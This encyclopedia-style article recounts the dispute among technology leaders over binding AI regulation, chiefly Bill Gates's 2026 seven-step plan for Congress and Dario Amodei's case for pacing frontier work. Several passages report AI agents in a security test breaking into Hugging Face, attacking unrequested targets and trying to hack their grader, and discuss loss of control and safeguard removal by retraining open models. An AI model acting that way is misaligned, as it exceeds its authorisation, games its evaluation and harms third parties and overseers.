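# Bill Gates and the dispute among technology leaders over outside controls on AI

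## What the dispute is about and how it began

Technology leaders have argued publicly since 2014 over who should decide how fast and how safely private companies build powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Some would leave the decision to the companies, others want governments to set limits, and some want the most advanced work to stop. The argument grew sharper in 2026, when Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for safeguards beyond companies' own rules and for a law from Congress. He did so in an interview broadcast on 27 September, according to KSL's *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*.

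Self-regulation means safety rules that companies write for themselves and can change or drop. External controls are binding limits that someone outside the company, usually a government, sets or enforces. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. (A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT.) A worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, underlies the dispute. People also worry about one possible route to it, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn, with little or no human work. If that process ran fast, rules written after the first serious accident might come too late, which is a good part of the case for early controls. Open-weight models are hard to regulate with almost any control because anyone can download,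 run and alter their trained parameters, so a regulator who finds a fault after release cannot recall the copies.

### The range of possible controls

The lightest outside control is disclosure. A company must publish what it knows about a model, such as its own test results, or report serious incidents to an authority, but it need not change the model. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, accepted the principle at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. He said companies should publish a model's strengths and weaknesses before releasing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

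An outside audit goes further by requiring the company to let an independent assessor check its claims. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked at the same hearing whether independent laboratories should issue scorecards for AI models, similar to nutrition labels on food, and Altman called it "a great idea". Gary Marcus, a scientist and founder of AI companies who testified alongside Altman, pointed out that if a model's training data included the test material, a good score reveals little about how the model will handle something new. An auditor therefore also needs to know what was in the training data. The most intrusive kind of audit uses an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's.

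Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Marcus compared it to a clinical trial, with independent scientists getting access before wide release. If the evaluator can only report a problem, the company may release the model anyway, but if a government can delay or refuse the release, evaluation becomes close to licensing.

Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before it builds or releases a model above some threshold, and can lose that permission if it does not meet safety standards. Altman described the threshold in terms of a model's capabilities, which are hard to know before the model exists. A regulator could instead base it on the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure but only an indirect measure of danger.

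Limits on speed or capability restrict development itself. A company might have to cap the computing power it uses for training, or wait between one generation of models and the next. Pacing is the milder version, in which developers deliberately slow frontier work so that safety work can keep up. A pause halts frontier development until stated conditions are met. By early 2023, OpenAI had itself suggested a limit on development, writing that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted the passage and replied that this point had come.

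The strictest control is a ban, which forbids companies to build a certain kind of system at all. The same institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories would lift it only once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably. A ban with conditions for lifting it resembles a very long pause, although this one would cover only superintelligence.

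A company could do most of these things voluntarily, but a control is external only if somebody else can compel it. At any point on the scale, rules can apply to models or to what people do with them. Christina Montgomery, who testified for IBM at the 2023 hearing, wanted to regulate particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and not the technology itself. Under that approach, a business that deploys AI in a high-risk setting must assess its effects and attest that it has done so, whereas a licence applies to the developer before anybody has used the model. The difference matters most to people who fear the model itself, because a system that might escape its makers' control is dangerous even before it has customers.

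### From Musk's first warnings to the quarrel of 2017

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was the first of the prominent technology leaders in this dispute to ask for government involvement. On 2 August 2014 he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and spoke of the view that "there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international. Reporters in the room disagreed about whose view it was. In Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he described it as his own growing inclination, while in The Register's report (2014) he attributed it to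 scientists.

Musk's fellow executives were not persuaded. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited him to dinner in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014 with two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory to try to change his mind, but Musk held to his view. A few weeks later, Metz reported, Musk telephoned one of the researchers, Yann LeCun, to ask for the names of AI specialists who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. He has been on both sides of the matter ever since. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and helped to found OpenAI, then a laboratory whose declared aim was to build superintelligence safely.

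Gates joined the discussion in January 2015 with mixed views. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported that he wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January, adding that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He expected that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, and that the greater danger would come a few decades later. A forum post, *Bill Gates*, reproduces part of an interview with the magazine Backchannel from the week before, in which he said he was "certainly not in the camp" of people who wanted to halt or slow AI, but added that he stood nearer to Musk than to Google on the question. He thought the conflict between a powerful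 AI's goals and human ones deserved study, but he did not yet ask for a law.

A year later, a Reddit user asked Gates directly about regulation. He replied, "I haven't seen any concrete proposal on how you would do the regulation" (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*). He still thought the subject was worth discussing, less because machines might escape human control than because he saw danger "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence".

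By July 2017 Musk was more definite. He told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that it had to be regulated early, because "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late", according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). His request was fairly modest. He wanted government to begin by gaining insight into the actual state of research, which as a control is little more than disclosure. Some of the governors still doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology that was in development.

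Zuckerberg answered that month during a live video from his back garden. He thought people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were negative and "pretty irresponsible". He was concerned that alarm might delay the benefits of AI, chiefly in health care and self-driving cars. On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg, whose understanding of it was "limited". Most of the experts that journalists consulted in 2017 sided with Zuckerberg. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, cited the machine-learning professor Pedro Domingos, who complained that attempts to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers had had no effect. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told an audience in 2018 that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument"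 among AI scientists.

Gates moved a little towards the sceptics in an interview that VentureBeat (2017) reported in September 2017. He said the control problem that worried Musk "isn't something that people should feel is imminent". He added that people should neither panic nor ignore the possibility that the problem would eventually emerge. At this stage the two men disagreed about timing, and there was no frontier model on the market that could settle the question.

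### The pause letter, the Senate and the extinction statement

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 shifted the dispute from hypothetical machines to actual products. Gates had tested OpenAI's technology and in March 2023 published an essay calling it "the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface", the windows and icons that made computers usable by non-specialists. He also wrote that the world needed to establish "rules of the road" so that AI's benefits would far outweigh its harms. Musk commented that Gates's understanding of AI was limited in their early meetings and "still is", much as he had said of Zuckerberg.

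The Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wrote that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for lasting controls, including dedicated regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

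Several technology leaders signed it nonetheless. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatories by September, but no general pause followed.

Gates did not support the letter's call for a pause. *‘It won’t solve the challenges’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he told Reuters on 3 April, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." He did not see who could stop, and asked, "would every country in the world agree to stop, and why to stop". He said the technology had huge benefits and that the task was to identify the tricky areas. His objection to asking one group to pause does not fit the letter, whose signatories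 had asked every key actor to stop and governments to step in if the laboratories would not. His international objection is harder to answer, because the letter did not explain how governments would reach or enforce a common moratorium. Gates was also not a disinterested observer, since Microsoft, the company he co-founded, had put a further $10 billion into OpenAI that January.

At the Senate hearing in May, Altman proposed a different remedy, a government agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke those licences, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He told the senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models", The Washington Times reported, and suggested combining licences with compulsory testing. When Marcus pressed him to name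 his worst fear, he said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal afterwards called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs".

It was unusual for the head of a leading AI company to volunteer this, and opinions differed on how to take it. Marcus also wanted government involved, but he warned the same senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us", and that people had little reason to trust them with so much money at stake. He said OpenAI had begun by promising to benefit humanity free of any need for financial return, and seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft.

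Two weeks after the hearing, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. The heads of three leading AI companies had now endorsed a fear that Zuckerberg had called irresponsible six years earlier. More than 350 people signed initially, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta, the renamed parent company of Facebook, had signed. Gates is listed as a signatory in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement's brevity helps explain how so many could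 agree to it. Because it commits signatories to no particular control, supporters of licensing, supporters of a pause and executives who meant to carry on as before could all sign.

Gates was calmer in another essay that July. He argued that societies could manage the risks of AI by learning from how they had handled earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, calculators and classroom computers. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think". By December 2026 he had changed his mind about at least some of those precedents. He wrote in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that the comparison with personal computers and the internet was "totally misleading" because no earlier tool could think like a human.

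In September 2023 Gates and Musk both took part in a Senate forum on AI. PYMNTS's *Musk and Gates Offer Senate Dueling Visions of AI* reported that Musk thought AI could end humanity, while Gates thought it might save it. Musk had been asking for oversight for years, and Gates had wanted rules since that spring. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and therefore about how strict the rules should be.

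### The four positions of 2026

Gates now supports binding law. He told Congress in December 2026 that he has always wanted technology to move "as fast as possible", but that about AI "my feelings are different" (Stan, 2026, *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*). Of the seven steps he proposed, the one that most directly affects frontier developers would require safety testing, government oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*. These measures come from the middle and lighter end of the scale of controls, well short of a pause.

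Some heads of AI companies propose limits on their own industry, including on its pace. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a joint letter asking Congress for more safeguards against the use of AI to make biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, 2026). Support for such limits can change over time. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he praised American entrepreneurship and urged the country to keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his licensing proposal two years earlier.

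Supporters of a halt want frontier development, or at least the pursuit of superintelligence, to stop until someone can show that it is safe. Their position builds on the 2023 letter, but the 2025 statement goes further because its proposed ban has no fixed end and would last until there is scientific consensus and public consent. The statement had about 134,000 signatures by 2026.

Those who favour company leadership would leave safety mainly to the developers, with government as a partner or customer more than a supervisor. When Gates published an essay in August 2026 warning that the world was unprepared for AI, CTV News expected resistance from many in Silicon Valley and from the Trump administration, who blame AI's bad reputation on "doomer" attitudes among some technology leaders. Preemption and the White House Accord recur in this camp's arguments. Preemption means that a federal law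 overrides state laws on the same subject, and it matters here because states have written their own AI bills. The White House Accord is the voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, two days after the broadcast in which Gates called for safeguards beyond self-regulation.

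## Bill Gates's case for binding law

Gates made his case between August and December 2026 in an essay, a television interview and an open letter, becoming more specific about the law he wanted. On 26 August, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) wrote that a turbulent era of AI had arrived and that the world needed a plan to make the good outweigh the bad. In a taped interview broadcast on NBC's "Meet the Press" on 27 September, he said that politicians and law enforcement had to join the discussion of safeguards and monitoring, and that these had to be "a required thing", according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick. His open letter of 4 December, addressed to the members and members-elect of the 120th Congress, listed seven steps for their first 100 days, starting in January 2027. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*,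 called it a rare request for specific domestic laws from a man whose political work over two decades has mostly concerned subjects such as global health.

Gates argues that AI can replace human thinking, which no earlier technology could do, so its effects will be larger and faster than most people expect. In his view, governments are not ready for those effects, and the companies that build AI cannot prepare society for them, because much of the work lies outside their expertise and voters have not chosen them to do it. He concludes that elected governments must make the rules, and that they must start before the damage is obvious, because new institutions take years to build.

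### Why he rejects the comparison with personal computers

Gates now thinks that comparing AI to the personal computer or the internet leads people to underestimate what is coming. People who make the comparison usually mean that AI will change a great deal, but slowly enough for workers and institutions to adjust. Gates, who made his fortune in personal computing, was himself recommending the lessons of past technologies as late as July 2023.

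Gates's main reason is that AI competes with people at thinking. *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the August text, gives the example of American workers who moved from farms to offices. Their new jobs required human thought, which no machine could supply. If machines can do the new jobs too, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move to. The move off the farms also took several generations, whereas a company can start using a new AI model within days of its release. Gates expects robots to compete with people at some physical tasks as well, in construction and hospitality for example, by the end of the decade. He thinks many Americans underestimate robots because much of the advanced work on them is happening in other countries, chiefly China.

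Gates also addresses a common reason for doubt, the mistakes AI models make. Not long ago they failed at simple Sudoku puzzles and could not count the Rs in "strawberry". He says researchers are fixing the problem quickly by creating models that check their own work.

Gates's language grew stronger over the autumn. In August he called comparisons with past innovations "misleading" and said he expected AI to soon be substantially better than people at "many tasks". In the December letter he called the comparisons "totally misleading", changed "many tasks" to "most tasks", and added that "there is no limit to how much better it can become".

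The point about thinking is the strongest part of this argument. It holds even if AI does not improve without limit, since an AI that matched people at most office work and then stopped improving would still break the old pattern. The point about speed is weaker, because a model can improve within months while a hospital or a bank takes years to reorganise around it. If reorganisation sets the pace, the personal computer is a better guide than Gates allows. On jobs, at least, his case for acting early rests more on a forecast than on damage already done. He concedes that AI has so far hit white-collar jobs only "modestly", and that employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen among young workers but not among their older colleagues.

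### What changed his mind

In May 2023 Gates still wanted the leading developers to continue their work. He told ABC that "if you just pause the good guys" and nobody else, "you're probably hurting yourself" (Fortune, 2023). He has since changed his view, mostly citing how quickly the technology has improved and how little anyone has done to prepare.

In a January 2026 letter, Gates wrote that AI already made software developers "at least twice as efficient" and that warehouse work and telephone support would be next. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that he suggested the world use 2026 to prepare, and that he wanted governments as well as markets to guide the use of AI. He still expected an era of unprecedented progress to begin within a decade. By August, he wrote that the smartest cybersecurity experts he knew were scared about the next few years. KRDO quoted his complaint that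 he saw no evidence of leaders and experts adequately confronting the challenges, and that "there is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era".

Gates is still enthusiastic about the tools. GeekWire quoted him in August as saying that in terms of productivity "we are in heaven". The same productivity gains alarm him, because software that doubles what one employee can do may also let an employer manage with fewer employees. He makes a partial exception for programming, where he expects lower costs to create new demand.

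The August essay contains his clearest account of the conflict. He wrote that he had wished for faster innovation for as long as he could remember, but that his feelings about AI were "more complicated". He wanted the benefits to come quickly and the problems slowly, but they were arriving together. The people who most needed time to adjust, such as an accounting worker whose employer installs a bot, had the least. In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he vowed to raise AI, alongside global health, in every conversation with a world leader. He acknowledged that this was an odd position for him after a career spent promoting computers.

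### Which dangers he puts first

The August essay covers harms as different as fraud, mass unemployment, autonomous weapons and children who never learn to make friends. Gates explains that AI makes deliberate misuse easier. Instructions for bombs, biological weapons and computer viruses were online long before modern AI, but an attacker needed skill to act on them, and AI can supply much of that skill. A model that finds a security flaw for a company to repair can also help a criminal exploit it. Gates writes that nobody has yet managed to separate the harmful ability from the useful one. He adds that AI will strengthen those who already have power, since it will make it easier for governments to kill without a human decision and to monitor and manipulate public opinion.

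Gates also lists loss of control among the dangers of AI. KRDO quoted his warning that increasingly capable models might start to work against human interests and that "we could lose control". He also wrote that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". In the same passage, however, he said that people and institutions would "eventually" not be the only ones with the power to use AI for harm.

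Gates has not dismissed the danger of losing control of AI, although coverage of the September interview gave that impression. Chen (2026), in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*, summarised him as saying that "the more present danger is bad actors with access to AI tools". The wording is Chen's, and it compares only how soon the dangers will arrive, so it does not imply that loss of control is unlikely or would do little harm. Gates had put the dangers in much the same order in January, when he wrote that a non-government group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon was a greater risk than a natural pandemic. GeekWire described this as his top concern about AI. In 2017 he said that loss of control was not imminent, but he now says that early signs of unintended behaviour are already here.

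Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, reported that Gates used the figure in the title when warning about AI in the wrong hands. Gates also called AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near" and thought neither a kill switch nor self-regulation would be enough, according to the same report. A developer can use a kill switch to shut down its own system, but not a copy of the model that a criminal group is running on its own computers, so it is a poor answer to misuse, the danger Gates expects soonest.

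Putting terrorism ahead of loss of control is open to challenge. Reuters traced the sudden support for federal action in 2026 to OpenAI's disclosure in July that an autonomous AI agent had gone rogue during a security test and hacked into another company. No criminal was directing it. The incident makes it harder to treat loss of control as a problem for later, though it does not show that loss of control will kill more people than terrorism.

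On 3 December, Gates told a conference held by the news outlet Axios that significant cyberattacks would make headlines every week in the coming years, and that he hoped such incidents would get the United States to "wake up". That hope is reasonable for harms that begin small and grow, but his greatest fear is an attack with an engineered disease, and the first successful one could already be a catastrophe.

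### Why he would not leave safety to the companies

Gates objects to self-regulation largely on grounds of authority. He wrote in August that it was "great" that some AI companies were proposing solutions to problems their technology raised, but that nobody should expect them to lead. He said some of the problems are outside their expertise, and "in a democratic society it's not their role to decide these things". He would give the decisions to a public process that includes elected officials, educators, health workers and community leaders. He also sees a role for religious leaders, and praised Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI as a strong foundation.

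Under this argument, a company could keep every safety promise it made and still have no right to decide how much risk millions of other people should bear, so better voluntary promises would not answer the objection. Gates asked Congress for legal duties nine weeks after the leading companies signed the White House Accord.

Competition is another reason Gates wants to act quickly. He wants the countries that host the leading developers, and those that control critical parts of the supply chain, to begin meeting now on shared norms, before competition makes cooperation harder. Among companies, a developer that delays a model for further tests may lose customers to one that does not, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage.

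In September he said more bluntly, "No one thinks self-regulation is enough." This is wrong, since some technology leaders would still leave safety mainly to developers. But agreement was wider than in earlier years. Reuters reported in the same article that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had all called for slower development of increasingly capable systems.

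Gates presents binding rules as the moderate course. In August he warned that without solutions, some groups would push to stop AI development and deployment altogether. A general halt would delay benefits he wants to keep. He expects AI to help small hospitals without specialists diagnose emergencies, and to give poor farmers better advice on seeds, weather and livestock disease than the richest farmers get today. He therefore asks for supervision of the most advanced models while hoping that ordinary uses will spread faster.

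### The seven steps

The letter opens with two steps that would increase the use of AI. Gates wants lawmakers and their staff to use it to analyse legislation, budgets and government data. He also wants Congress to fund trials of AI in public services, which would make it easier to get benefits and health care while keeping human help available. Neither step restrains developers, but familiarity with AI might improve the laws that follow, since legislators who have used current models are better placed to judge claims about them.

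Third, he asks for a central body in the executive branch with the power to direct AI policy across federal agencies. In August he had warned governments against dividing the subject among "multiple bureaucratic fiefdoms". Under the present arrangement, a single model might concern separate agencies for labour, health, security and trade, and none would be responsible for the whole. Marsano says the proposed body would oversee strategy, standards and regulation. Its place in the executive branch is also a weakness, because a president who disliked regulation could use it to make every agency regulate less.

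On jobs, Gates asks for better tracking of losses caused by AI, retraining that begins now, and tax rules that favour employing people over automating their work. He wants Congress to prepare for losses large enough to require intervention like that of the Great Depression or the COVID pandemic. Marsano reported that Gates argued that "only the federal government has the capacity to respond at the necessary scale" and cited the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War. In the August essay, Gates had recalled that US unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933. He did not predict that AI would match that figure, but he thought that jobs lost to AI, unlike those lost in the 1930s, would not return with the next economic upturn.

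He would also reserve some work for people, a category he calls "Human Reserved" in the August essay. He gives two reasons. The economic one is that a 55-year-old who has spent a career in construction cannot easily move to a job in elder care and find it fulfilling, so society might bring machines into some occupations over years or decades. The other is that some acts ought to come from a person. A robot could tell a patient about an incurable disease, he wrote, "yet it shouldn't". In the letter he names teaching as a candidate. He had earlier taken a milder position on education and mental health care, describing them as mixed cases in which a human remains in charge and uses the technology.

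In the sixth step, Gates wants federal standards for the AI companions that children use, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. The standards would require age checks and ban designs intended to replace human relationships. He draws on his childhood in Seattle, where he had few friends and learned to get on with different kinds of people only through hard work and his mother's help. He doubts he would have made the effort if an AI companion had always been available and never angry with him.

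The last step is stronger defence against cyberattacks and biological threats, including an early warning system that uses AI. According to Fried, Gates also calls for cooperation with other countries, including China, on these risks, and wants progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027.

### The rules for the most powerful models

Most of these steps give work to the government or change taxes that employers pay. Besides the standards for children's companions, only the fifth step would place legal duties directly on AI developers. Under it, companies would have to report serious incidents, and they would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. Congress would ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove their safeguards, and federal regulators would get the power to enforce the restrictions.

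Sharing evaluations before a model is released gives officials time to act first. As Fried describes it, companies would have to share the results but would not have to wait for approval. The value of this duty depends on the tests, because a company that chooses its own can pass them and still miss the danger that matters. Someone outside the company would therefore have to define an adequate evaluation, and the central body that Gates proposes could do this.

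Incident reporting covers failures that tests miss. A model may behave well in an evaluation and badly after thousands of customers have connected it to their email, bank accounts and software. If every developer must report serious failures, a regulator can notice that two companies have had the same problem, which neither might otherwise learn. Reporting also covers harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, which a duty that applies at release does not. The OpenAI agent that attacked another company did so during a test. A rule aimed mainly at loss of control would probably have to apply before release, from the time a company first runs a powerful model inside its own systems.

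The ban on removable safeguards is the most restrictive part of Gates's plan. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Once people can download the parameters, they can retrain the model until it stops refusing and run it without monitoring. The ban would therefore prohibit most open-weight releases above whatever threshold Congress chose, unless someone invented safeguards that survive retraining. It responds to the fear Gates expressed in January about terrorists with open-source tools. Other technologists are most likely to fight this part of his plan, because many of them regard open models as a protection against concentrated power.

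Enforcement distinguishes binding law from self-regulation. The law's strictness would depend on whether the regulator could delay a release, impose fines afterwards, or both.

In October Gates called AI more dangerous than cars, planes and drugs, according to TMZ's *Bill Gates Warns A.I. Is Most Dangerous Technology Ever, Wants Trump Meeting* (2026). The comparison supports outside control but does not settle what kind. In the United States a new medicine or airliner design needs government approval before sale, whereas carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and face recalls if they do not. Gates's fifth step, which combines company evaluations with a regulator, is closer to the rules for cars. That is surprisingly light regulation for a technology he considers more dangerous than any of the three, and it suits open-weight releases badly because nobody can recall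 them. The outright ban on removable safeguards makes sense as a way to cover those releases.

Gates also wrote that he agreed with two recent essays, one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the other by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The two proposals differ, so his endorsement shows the general direction he favours but not which proposal he would choose where they conflict.

### Whether the remedies are too vague or too costly

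The complaint of vagueness had some force in August. Gates called for new institutions and for regular meetings of economists, technologists, labour experts, business leaders and workers to find out where existing institutions were failing. Fortune (2026) summarised the ending of the 12-page essay as a call for governments to build "new institutions and frameworks". These proposals gave legislators nothing specific to vote on. The December letter fairly answers that complaint, since a committee could turn a duty to share evaluations or report incidents into a bill.

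Some terms still need definition, above all "sufficiently powerful". If the threshold is too low, the law will cover university projects and small firms, and if it is too high, a dangerous model may fall below it. A fixed threshold will also become outdated as smaller models gain abilities that only the largest once had. But Congress seldom settles such details itself. It can state the purpose in law and have an agency revise the threshold as models change, which is one practical reason to create a competent regulator before agreeing on every number.

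Gates said in the September interview that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry, according to the Pakistani news channel Geo News. This is plausible for shared evaluations and incident reports, at least for large developers that already test their models and would mainly have to hand over the results. It is less plausible for a company whose business depends on open-weight releases, because the fifth step could forbid its main product. Retraining and income support could cost far more than either measure, but Gates ties that spending to the size of the job losses. If the losses are small, much of the money won't be needed.

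### Whether anyone can define a tax on automation

In the August essay, Gates proposed taxing robots and AI tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that AI companies use to measure and charge for a model's work. He began with the fact that, under existing law, employers pay payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the whole price of a robot at once as a business expense. This encourages employers to choose machines even when the two cost the same. He argued that a new tax would slow that shift a little and raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net.

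Oren Etzioni, who in 2018 had called worry about superintelligence a fringe argument, said of the essay that Gates "has the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places", in comments to ABC News reported by Good Morning America. He thought it made sense for Congress to tax robots that replace workers, but compared a tax on tokens to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter".

The comparison is a good one because tokens measure how much a model is used, not how many people it displaces. A student getting help with algebra and a company that has just closed its call centre both use tokens. Gates wants to exempt purely beneficial uses, such as cheaper medicine and education, but a tax office would then have to know what each customer was using the model for. Taxing robots would be similarly difficult, because officials would have to decide whether a dishwasher or an automated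 warehouse counts as a robot.

Gates answers his critics more on efficiency than on definition. He accepts that the tax is not economically optimal, but says the critics overlook the broader value of work, and that a society enriched by AI could afford "a little inefficiency". His own example shows how little such a tax might achieve. He imagines a worker paid $20 an hour losing the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. The tax would have to double the robot's cost to remove the employer's saving. A smaller tax would mostly raise revenue, which would still be useful if it paid for the worker's retraining.

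In the December letter, Gates asks more generally for tax laws that favour human employment over automation. Congress could do that without defining a token or a robot, by cutting payroll taxes or ending the immediate deduction for equipment. But ending the deduction would also make useful machinery more expensive, so the economic cost would remain.

### Gates's ties to Microsoft

Some critics doubt Gates's motives. Dragu (2026) raised these doubts in *Bill Gates Joins Regulation Chorus Despite Ties to AI Funding*, published in the conservative magazine The New American, and also mocked Gates's work on climate and vaccines. Gates does have ties to OpenAI. He had worked with the company since 2016, and Fortune put Microsoft's investment in it at $13 billion by July 2023. He has now endorsed a proposal from OpenAI's leaders.

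This interest could bias his view in either direction. When he opposed a pause in 2023, critics could say he was protecting Microsoft's investment. Now that he wants regulation, they can say he is protecting it from smaller rivals. Because the suspicion fits both positions, it cannot by itself show that either is wrong. Considering whom each proposal would help is more useful. A tax on tokens would raise the price of services that Microsoft and OpenAI sell, and OpenAI would be among the first companies subject to enforceable duties on the most advanced models. Both measures would work against the interest that critics attribute to him. The ban on removable safeguards would not, because it would restrict the open-weight models that compete with both companies' paid services.

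## Company heads who propose limits on their own industry

The two essays Gates endorsed in December come from people with a more direct interest in the rules than he has. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman are the chief executive and president of OpenAI. Both companies build frontier models, and either proposal would at times prevent them from training a new model or making full use of a finished one.

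Competition is a large part of why these company heads ask for limits, as it is for Gates. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious laboratories would fall behind without shared rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The companies cannot easily solve this among themselves. Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The obvious difficulty is competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree about their products.

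### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

Amodei changed his mind within a year. Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he already called AI an existential risk but thought nobody could slow it, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He added that stricter regulation might become necessary if AI systems grew more threatening.

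By 12 September he wanted to slow development itself. One of the two reasons Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its own successors. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published findings in November that support this claim. Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

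His other reason was the incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, and they tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too, so he did not treat this one as a single rival's carelessness.

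Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if spent on alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intended. A common objection to slowing down is that nobody would know what to do with the time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for its pause, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

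This is a fair answer to the objection, but if more capable models always make better research subjects, there will always be a reason to build one more generation before stopping to study it. The argument explains why time is worth more now than in 2023, but not how far development should go before safety research has caught up.

Amodei still rejects a full halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from the technology. He also thinks companies can build it safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

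### From three steps to five principles

The September essay proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, looking at the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

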